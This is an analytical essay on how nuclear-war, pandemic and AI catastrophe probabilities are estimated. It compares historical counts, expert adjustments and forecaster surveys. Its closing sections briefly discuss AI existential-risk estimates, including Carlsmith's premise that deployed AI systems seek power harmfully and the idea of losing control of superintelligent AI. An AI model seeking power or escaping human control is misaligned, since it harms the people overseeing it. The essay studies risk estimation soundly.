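In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. They argue that in several of these cases, individuals prevented disaster by disobeying rules or political guidance. They also warn against taking comfort from the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea, since little information about those countries' weapons is public.

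The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion in *“On the Brink”—Really?* (2017). He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had acted carefully. In his view, none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, some were very far from it, and luck does not explain why none led to war.

The two sides can agree on what happened in an incident and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Stanislav Petrov had no hard evidence that the missile warning of 1983 was false when he broke protocol and stopped it. Lewis and colleagues can call that luck. Tertrais can answer that Petrov was careful and that careful people are one of the safeguards. Which side is right depends on how many other officers would have done the same, and we cannot tell that from one officer's decision. If nine in ten would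 have, the system was fairly safe at that step, but if only one in ten would have, the outcome was mostly luck.

The American alarm figures give Tertrais some support. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 missile display conferences, of which six led to threat assessments and none to a missile attack conference. This suggests that the system catches its errors. But none of those alarms came during a crisis on the scale of 1962, when commanders might have accepted weaker evidence of an attack. The argument that safeguards work is therefore stronger for calm periods than for the crises that most worry Lewis and colleagues.

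Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, turned a pessimistic reading of the incidents into a number. The article estimates a 61% chance of nuclear war over the 66 years after 1945, with all of the risk assigned to the Cold War. It combines three routes:

| Route to nuclear war | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A crisis leads directly to war | 13% |
| An accident or false alarm leads to war | 44% |
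| A large conventional war turns nuclear | 19% |
| At least one of the three | 61% |

An estimate of 61% is compatible with the absence of nuclear war, because it leaves a 39% chance of avoiding one. Lundgren also allowed for that absence in calculating the figure. For example, he began his estimate for the Cuban missile crisis halfway between Bundy's 1% and the midpoint of Kennedy's range, which gave 21%. He lowered this to 11.5% because neither a major military provocation nor a nuclear war followed. He then assumed that all the other Cold War crises together had been as dangerous as that one, and lowered the estimate to 7.5% because they ended peacefully.

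The estimate for accidents depends heavily on how the 1983 warning handled by Petrov is classified. Lundgren counted 100 units of risk, assigning more units to more dangerous mishaps, and found only one mishap that anyone had mistaken for an enemy attack. This was the 1983 warning, which he classed as a mistake by the Soviet command because Petrov's report went against the expected procedure. Given the mishaps that occurred during the Cold War, the estimated chance of nuclear war was 35% with this incident and 15% without it. Someone who shared Tertrais's view could count the same event as a safeguard that worked, and would get a much lower estimate.

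Launch policy matters even more in Lundgren's model. He assumed that from 1976 the superpowers were under pressure to launch on warning, before incoming missiles landed. If they had been under that pressure for the whole Cold War, the expected risk from accidents would have been 71%, compared with 18% if they had never been under it. The yearly risk would have been about 2.8% compared with 0.45%, a sixfold difference.

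Lundgren's 61% estimate fell to 16% when he halved or doubled ten of the model's inputs, each in the direction that lowered the risk, and rose to 95% when he changed them in the opposite direction. The 61% is equivalent to about 2.1% for each year of the Cold War. Applying that rate to 2026 would require another adjustment for changes in crises, alarms and launch policies since 1989.

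## Adjustment by experts and forecasters

When estimators cannot determine from counts and models how far a hazard has changed, they rely on judgment. An expert or practiced forecaster starts with a published rate and raises or lowers it to account for what is different now. Two well-informed people can adjust the same rate in opposite directions.

### One estimate moved two ways

In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities combined earlier estimates and put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at about 0.38% a year. That matches the simple average of the three estimates she collected that are specific to those two countries.

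| Estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken launches, 2013 | 0.9% |
| Survey of 50 national security experts, 2015 | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc., 2018 | 0.01% |

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Their estimate is one-ninetieth of the highest, so the average depends heavily on the method used. Barrett and colleagues' model accounts for more than three-quarters of the sum of the three estimates, although it covers only wars that start by mistake. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is only 0.13% because it gives low estimates more influence than the ordinary average does. If the superforecasters' estimate had been 0.001%, the ordinary average would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen by more than half.

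In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a forecasting team called Samotsvety estimated the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear strike. The team thought Rodriguez's figure of 0.38% was too pessimistic, because governments had new ways to de-escalate and had learned from close calls. Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert who had worked on the Senate's approval of New START, took this as a downward adjustment and objected to it. He pointed out that the team's example of a new method, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and that lessons from close calls would matter only if they had reached the two presidents who could order a launch. For these reasons, and because most arms control treaties had collapsed and the United States and Russia were both developing low-yield weapons, he raised the figure to 0.65%, without yet accounting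 for the invasion.

These are good reasons to think that relations had become less stable, but they do not justify a factor of 1.7 rather than 1.2 or 3. The choice of average affected the estimate more than this adjustment did. Samotsvety replied that it had started from the geometric mean of 0.13%, and Scoblic accepted that using it would lower his own estimate somewhat. Multiplying 0.13% by 1.7 gives 0.22%, about a third of his original figure.

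The two sides then allowed for the war in Ukraine in different ways. Samotsvety raised its baseline about sixfold, to 0.8% for the following year. Scoblic multiplied a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO by a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which gives 1.25%. The 5% is the midpoint of a range from zero to 10%, and the 25% combines his own view with an informal poll of nuclear experts. Their baselines had differed by a factor of five, but their final estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6. This closer agreement is weak reassurance, since a modest change to any one of these judgments would have moved the estimates apart again.

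### From a nuclear exchange to a strike on London

The gap widens at the later steps of the calculation, for which there are no past cases at all.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed residents fail to leave first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
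| Someone still in central London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of dying within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The second and third rows together account for a factor of ten in the fifteenfold difference. Samotsvety argued that each stage of a nuclear war would offer chances to stop, and that Russia would hesitate to strike a country with its own nuclear weapons. Scoblic answered that Russian doctrine lists political centers as targets, and that leaders under extreme time pressure may act on instinct. He also cited the general in charge of US nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that an annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

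The two sides also disagreed about where to start in the absence of evidence. Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable and then went higher. Samotsvety listed four possible outcomes, from a single accident to escalation as far as London. Treating them as equally likely gives 25%, and the team then went lower. Scoblic pointed out that someone could make escalation look as unlikely as they pleased by dividing "containment" into many separate outcomes. His even odds also depend on how the possibilities are divided, in this case into two. This is the reference class problem again, applied to imagined outcomes instead of past events.

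Part of the disagreement about leaving London came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic imagined people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun, while Samotsvety assumed that its readers would leave at an earlier warning sign. Using 25% in both columns reduces the overall gap from a factor of 15 to less than six. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether leaders could control a nuclear war once it had started.

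The team's averages also don't show how much its members disagreed. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes what is evidently the same exercise, in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the monthly risk of death in London. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was about four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

### What 151 people thought in 2024

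*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The two organizations asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

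| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The fivefold gap between the experts and the superforecasters is smaller than the disagreement among the experts. Even the middle half of the experts' estimates spans a factor of more than 18. Their opinions on familiar controversies do not explain much of this spread. Experts who thought deterrence was fragile gave somewhat higher estimates than those who thought it was robust, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

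The participants also estimated how likely certain events were by 2030, and how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if they knew each event would happen. These changes, expressed as multipliers, are adjustment factors.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear strike | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
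| War between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| War between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

Here a war means more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides in one calendar year. Individual answers varied widely around these medians. For a war between Russia and the United States, the middle half of the experts' multipliers runs from 1.5 to almost 12. An accidental explosion left the median forecast unchanged partly because some participants thought other states might mistake it for an attack, while others thought it would shock governments into being more careful.

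A multiplier for an event also implies an adjustment if the event does not happen. Suppose an expert holds the median views on Taiwan, with a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045, a 25% chance of an invasion by 2030, and a multiplier of 2.3. The risk with an invasion is then 11.5%, and the risk x without one has to satisfy

5% = 0.25 × 11.5% + 0.75 × x

which makes x about 2.8%. This expert should therefore lower the estimate by more than 40% if 2030 arrives without an invasion. More than half of the total risk lies in futures where China invades, although that does not mean that the catastrophe would take place over Taiwan. Because the medians come from different people, no single respondent necessarily holds this combination of views. But anyone who uses such a multiplier needs to make the downward adjustment too, or their estimate will only ever go up.

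Williams and colleagues asked participants what they would believe about the risk if they knew an event would occur, so the multipliers do not measure how much the event would cause the risk to rise. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would also reveal something about how reckless leaders had become. For proposed policies, they asked only about causal effects. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%.

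The way the researchers handled errors may have raised some multipliers slightly. They discarded answers that contradicted each other. They also treated an answer as a likely mistake if it implied that a new nuclear state would make catastrophe less likely, unless the written explanation showed that the respondent meant it. Respondents who shared Waltz's view that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer therefore had to explain it, while those with the opposite view did not.

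### How respondents used past frequencies

The survey gave participants historical data. For launches by mistake, it listed six published collections of close calls, which imply rates from one close call every two years to one every 24 years. The lowest rate comes from Tertrais, who counted only three cases in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. The rates therefore differed by a factor of 12, even before participants judged how dangerous a close call is.

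In their written explanations, respondents used those records to make forecasts in several ways. One assumed that half of all close calls are publicly known, added some for the smaller nuclear powers, and estimated about one close call a year. The respondent then assumed that about one in 20 would lead to catastrophe and answered 5%. But those assumptions imply one catastrophe every 20 years on average, which gives a 65% chance of at least one in the 21 years to 2045. The respondent seems to have confused the yearly rate of 5% with the probability for the whole period, giving an answer 13 times lower than their own assumptions imply.

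Another respondent, estimating the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion by 2030, started from 39 recorded accidents with nuclear weapons. Accidents had become rare, averaging 0.04 a year over the previous 25 years, which gives a 21.7% chance of at least one more within six years. The respondent gave 21.7% as the chance of a nuclear explosion, although none of the 39 accidents had caused one. With the half-event prior used earlier for nuclear war, no nuclear explosions in 39 accidents suggests a chance of about 1.25% per accident, or about 0.3% within six years.

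A third respondent built up a total of 3.04% from several parts. This person assumed a yearly base rate of 0.05% for ordinary tensions and accidents, and added a smaller amount for terrorism. Half of the total came from a different calculation. Nuclear-armed states might have 38 new leaders over the next 20 years, each with a 4% chance of being depressed and, if so, a 1% chance of a breakdown that leads to a launch:

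38 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 1.52%

The precision comes from the multiplication, since neither the 4% nor the 1% rests on any count of leaders.

Some respondents changed their estimates for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. One raised an answer from 0.1% to 0.46% after learning that 0.46% is the chance of rolling three sixes in a row, which seemed quite possible to them. Another, whose estimate was above 50%, added 50 percentage points for the collapse of arms control, 10 for the existence of nuclear stockpiles, 5 for weaker dialogue between leaders, and up to 10 for disinformation and similar influences. This method ignores past frequencies, and the total could exceed 100% if a respondent listed enough concerns.

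In the summaries by Williams and colleagues, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is a prominent reason for forecasts below 10%. The arguments for higher forecasts are mainly about changes such as the end of treaties, more frequent nuclear threats and new technology. So some participants started from the historical record and adjusted it, while others reasoned almost entirely from present conditions.

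### Judging escalation within a crisis

An estimate for the whole world combines the frequency of crises with the chance that one escalates. Carnegie Endowment examined escalation separately in three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of moving from each of these stages to the next:

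1. The crisis kills another 100 people.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

Participants could also give a probability for skipping stages. For one of the crises with China, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last stage, a nuclear attack on the United States, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the wait for an attack would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

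Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. If one person puts each of the five steps at 10% and another puts each at 1%, their estimates for the last stage are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Estimates from any long scenario chain, including those for nuclear war in general, can diverge in the same way unless data constrain some of the steps.

The participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. On average, each attributed 70 to 75% of the risk of reaching the last stage to just one of 16 possible routes. But for every crisis, the group named at least five different routes as the most likely. These estimates were more confident than the participants' comments in discussion, where most had stressed how hard it was to predict the course of escalation.

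About two-thirds of the answers implied that a nuclear war would be more likely to stop after the adversary's first use than to continue to a US response, and would be least likely to reach the United States. Those answers are closer to Samotsvety's view of escalation than to Scoblic's. However, the Carnegie Endowment counted a test or demonstration outside the adversary's own territory as nuclear use, and a conflict would be easier to contain after a demonstration over the sea than after an attack on a city.

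The workshops found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, whereas the larger survey found a fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters. But the workshops had so few participants, and their estimates varied so much, that a fivefold gap would have been almost impossible to detect. The study attributes the disagreement mainly to how little anyone understands escalation. That is probably right, but the exercise itself may have caused some of the spread, because some participants struggled with conditional probabilities and nobody could spot possible mistakes by comparing their estimates with others'.

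### Multiplying the risk of a man-made epidemic

Experts have also estimated an adjustment factor for biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

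Both the baseline and the fivefold increase are judgments, and historical data provide little evidence for either. If the 1977 influenza pandemic counts as human-caused, the baseline rate of 0.3% a year and the increased rate of 1.5% both fall well within the range estimated earlier, 0.03% to 6%. By the method used earlier for nuclear war, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

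Multiplying the whole baseline by five may also hide a much larger increase in one part of it. Suppose half of the 0.3% comes from laboratory accidents that AI does not affect. For the total to reach 1.5%, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would then have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot confirm or rule out such an increase, because it tested models older than those the experts were asked to imagine.

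### Whether the adjustments have been accurate

A few older forecasts can now be checked. In 2005, 79 experts on security and nuclear proliferation estimated the chance of a nuclear attack in a survey for US senator Richard Lugar. Rethink Priorities reports that their median estimates were 10% within five years and 20% within ten. One nuclear war in the 60 years to 2005 gives a base rate of 1.7% a year, while the ten-year estimate is equivalent to 2.2% a year. In effect, the experts had raised the historical rate by about a third.

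No attack took place. A 20% forecast gave that outcome an 80% chance, and a 2% forecast would have given it a 98% chance, so the decade without an attack favors 2% over 20% by odds of only 1.2 to 1. The number of experts doesn't change these odds, because all 79 were forecasting the same decade.

A less accurate forecaster can even get the better score on such a forecast. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true risk was 20% per decade, there was an 80% chance that the event would not happen in a given decade, and a forecaster who had put the risk lower would then score better than one who had correctly said 20%.

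| Forecast | Score after a quiet decade | Score after an attack | Average over many decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2% (too low) | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The correct forecast scores better on average, but the forecast that is too low scores better in four decades out of five. Someone with only one or two decades of results could easily conclude that the experts had been alarmist when they were right.

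The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, collected forecasts covering longer periods. Williams and colleagues report that in 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047. The median among 23 people without that expertise was 30%, so specialist knowledge made almost no difference. At the experts' implied rate of about 0.7% a year, the chance of getting from 1997 to 2026 without nuclear use was 82%. The experts should therefore have expected this outcome, but it would also have been likely if the true risk was much lower. Nor can it independently confirm what the Lugar survey seemed to show, because the period includes the same ten years.

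The forecasts for 2045 will be just as hard to judge if nothing happens.

| Forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 | Chance of no catastrophe | Odds by which a quiet period favors a 1% forecast over this one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 4 to 1 |

One forecast period without a catastrophe is evidence against very high forecasts, but it barely helps to decide between the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence because it is five times as likely under the experts' forecast, but the superforecasters could still have been right and the catastrophe bad luck.

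There are reasons to give the superforecasters more weight anyway. They have beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments, and their estimates were also lower than the experts' in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, so the difference is not limited to one survey. But Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for lasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The longer-range successes studied mostly involve things with plentiful data, such as economic growth or defense spending. Skill at short-range forecasting probably carries over to nuclear risk to some extent, but nobody has measured how much.

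To get an earlier indication of accuracy, the survey asked everyone to predict the median expert's answers. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. This is weak evidence that the highest forecasts come from poorer judges, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone with an unusual opinion is therefore likely to do badly on this test, whether or not the opinion is correct.

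The forecasts for 2030 offer a more direct test because they cover many events. Six of these are an invasion of Taiwan, an Iranian bomb, and wars between India and Pakistan, between Russia and a NATO country other than the United States, between China and the United States, and between the two Koreas. If the six were independent, the experts' medians would imply a 34% chance that none happens by 2030, and the superforecasters' medians a 46% chance. Six non-events would favor the superforecasters by only 1.4 to 1. Any events that did occur would be stronger evidence, but showing firmly which group forecasts better would require many more questions. Even then, the result would apply to the steps that lead to nuclear war, not to the final step of starting one.

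Some adjustments cannot be checked because the condition they depended on never occurred. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a US intelligence assessment from the fall of 2022. The assessment gave a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russian troops withdrew from the city that November without being encircled. By then, fear of nuclear use had apparently led the United States to begin a diplomatic campaign warning Moscow of the consequences. If the warnings worked, the forecast helped prevent the event it described, and the lack of a nuclear strike is not evidence that 50% was too high.

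## Whether adjustment removes the contrast with AI estimates

Critics of AI risk estimates often call them guesses, but are less critical of nuclear and pandemic estimates because those start from past events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

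A forecaster can count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no similar cases to count. Some people have proposed animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to extend the pattern to impacts that could threaten humanity. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. The forecaster is left with their own judgment, which a good record on other questions might support.

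Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling reliably which is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. A forecaster who rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

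They call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Their spectrum starts with coin tosses, for which past experience is a highly reliable guide. It then moves to car accidents, where an estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data, then to geopolitical events, and finally to extinction by AI. Nuclear war is a geopolitical event, so it would fall between car accidents and AI. But their argument about track records isn't specific to AI, since a forecaster who greatly overestimates the chance of extinction by nuclear war would be just as hard to catch.

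The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that nothing is wrong with this in principle, but they object to using the numbers in policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers have to judge unprecedented risks anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide a judgment that a number would make clear.

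Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and say that such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The last two estimates alone imply a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the first. Nobody could find that mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely". This is a good reason to use numbers, but consistent numbers can still be far from the truth, so the complaint that these estimates are unreliable still stands.

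Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgment themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be right as a principle of government, but it doesn't help determine which estimate is more accurate.

### Judgment in every estimate

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal rejects any sharp division between estimates that use made-up numbers and those that don't, because every estimate of existential risk uses some. Even plentiful data may not make an estimate reliable. Researchers have listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law. Extrapolating that power law to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next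 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously.

The thousands of counted attacks cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and extrapolating to extinction covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion, so the attack data provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

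In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) rate simple models built on past events "low" for rigor, below surveys that average experts' opinions, which they rate "medium". One reason is the dispute over bird flu experiments, in which Fouchier's estimate differed from Lipsitch and Inglesby's by more than seven orders of magnitude although both used the same kind of model. They rate detailed simulations much higher, but warn that these require skills and resources that few researchers in the field have.

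Anyone who adjusts a past frequency has to decide which years to count, how to measure exposure, how likely any later steps are and which way conditions have changed, and can't get these answers from the count alone. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that asked about nuclear, biological and AI risks, faced the same problem. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest, the most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were too small to count. Others used one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate changed the answer by a factor of ten or more, and another called adjustments for near misses "very subjective".

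These examples show that nuclear and pandemic estimates contain judgment, but its effect on the results varies. In the earlier calculations for nuclear war, starting the count in 1949 instead of 1945 cut the estimated rate by two-thirds, and the choice of exposure measure changed it by about a quarter. Hellman's two escalation probabilities changed his result 25-fold. Those differences are large, but the terrorism example involves a factor of billions. Whether adjustment removes the contrast with AI estimates therefore depends on which inputs are judgments and how much they can change the result.

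### Three estimates, input by input

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for existential risk from AI into a chain of premises, much as Hellman did for nuclear war. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises and his overall estimate of 5% by 2070. The first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%, so the overall estimate implies about 37% for the remaining premises combined.

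The table compares this chain with Hellman's and with the epidemic model of Marani and colleagues. "Counted" inputs come from recorded events, "extrapolated" inputs extend a counted pattern to or beyond the edge of the data, and "judged" inputs are opinions or assumptions.

| Estimate | Input | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hellman:** nuclear war from a crisis over Cuba | Events that could start a crisis | 0.06 a year | Counted |
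| | An event becomes a major crisis | 0.33 | Counted |
| | Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judged |
| | Its use leads to full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judged |
| **Marani and colleagues:** epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | Epidemics per year, 2000 to 2019 | 0.33 | Counted |
| | Share as intense as 1918 | 1 in 285 | Extrapolated |
| | Change in severity since 1945 | None | Judged |
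| **Carlsmith:** existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Judged, partly from trends |
| | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Judged |
| | Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Judged |
| | Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, for example causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Judged |
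| | This leads to existential catastrophe | About 37% (implied) | Judged |

Carlsmith's chain has no counted inputs, while Hellman's has two and the epidemic model has one. But a counted input can still be uncertain. Hellman's crisis rate of 2% a year comes from a single crisis, which is compatible with rates from 0.05% to 11%. That range is wider than the one his two judged steps produce together. The count also involved some judgment, since Hellman had to decide which events could have started a crisis.

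The main advantage of the counts is that they set a ceiling on the estimate. If both of Hellman's judged steps were certain, every major crisis over Cuba would end in full-scale war, and the estimate would be 2% a year, or 11% at the top of the range. If every step in Carlsmith's chain were certain, the estimate would be 100%. The ceiling depends on the assumption that crises are still about as common as before, but someone who thinks they have become ten times as common can be asked to identify the additional crises.

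Someone who thinks leaders would almost never escalate can make Hellman's estimate as small as they like, and someone who doubts Carlsmith's later premises can do the same with his. The 1918 influenza limits, to some extent, how low pandemic estimates can go, because a forecaster who puts the chance of another such pandemic near zero has to explain what has changed since then.

### Limits on a guess

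titotal distinguishes between two kinds of guess, which helps explain why some adjustments are safer than others. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. That range spans about five orders of magnitude, which limits how wrong the guess can be. The chance of human extinction has no such limits, so a bad guess about it can be wrong by far more.

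Some adjustment factors have obvious limits, as the guess about Tanzania did. The rate of nuclear crises might have doubled or halved since the Cold War, but if it had risen a thousandfold, there would be about 20 major crises over Cuba every year. Other factors have no obvious limits. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, estimates of the probability that one crisis would end in a nuclear attack on the United States differed by 20 orders of magnitude. People can bound an adjustment much more tightly when it concerns something they can observe, such as how often crises occur, than when it concerns what a leader would do in a situation that has never arisen.

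Evidence can also accumulate for Carlsmith's first two premises about AI, because companies' spending, the abilities of their systems and their incentives to deploy them are all observable. If both premises were certain, his total would rise from 5% to about 9.6%, but the uncertainty in the later premises would remain. Likewise, more data on crises would improve Hellman's estimate of the crisis rate but leave most of the uncertainty about escalation in place.

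Each serious nuclear crisis that ends peacefully is some evidence against very high probabilities of escalation, because the leaders involved could have launched nuclear weapons. The safe use of today's AI systems is weaker evidence about Carlsmith's later premises, which concern systems that may be much more capable.

Researchers are also giving AI estimates more structure. In 2020, Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead divides risks into scenarios and links each parameter to a measure of AI capabilities. But experts still supply the parameter values, along with language models simulating experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes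 checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge. AI estimates can therefore be structured more like nuclear scenario chains without being better supported by data.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same definitions for every hazard, so readers can compare disagreement across hazards. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

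The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The "gap" is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI figures from Hadshar, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Gap | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Gap |
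|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

For nuclear weapons, the gap grows from 2 at catastrophe to 7.4 at extinction, close to the 7.9 for AI extinction. Comparing nuclear catastrophe with AI extinction would therefore exaggerate how much more contentious AI is, because the outcomes differ. Disagreement about extinction is much larger for engineered pathogens than for AI.

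The superforecasters and experts disagree about nuclear weapons and AI for different reasons. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast shows roughly how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, this is about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. For AI, the shares are proportionally closer, at 18% and 25%, so most of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe will happen.

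For all three other hazards, most of the gap arises in the step from catastrophe to extinction. This is consistent with the idea that a historical record limits disagreement about the kinds of event it contains. The record barely limits forecasts of nuclear extinction, because 81 years without one give an upper limit of roughly 4% a year, nearly 4,000 times the superforecasters' implied yearly rate.

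These comparisons rest on only 13 nuclear experts and only seven experts on biological risk, who answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction in a separate survey without written reasons. A gap between medians also doesn't measure disagreement within a group. The middle half of the AI experts' extinction forecasts ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, and the Forecasting Research Institute found less disagreement overall about nuclear risks than about AI. The tournament is therefore good evidence that nuclear forecasts are much more contentious when the question is extinction, but weak evidence that they are as contentious as AI forecasts.

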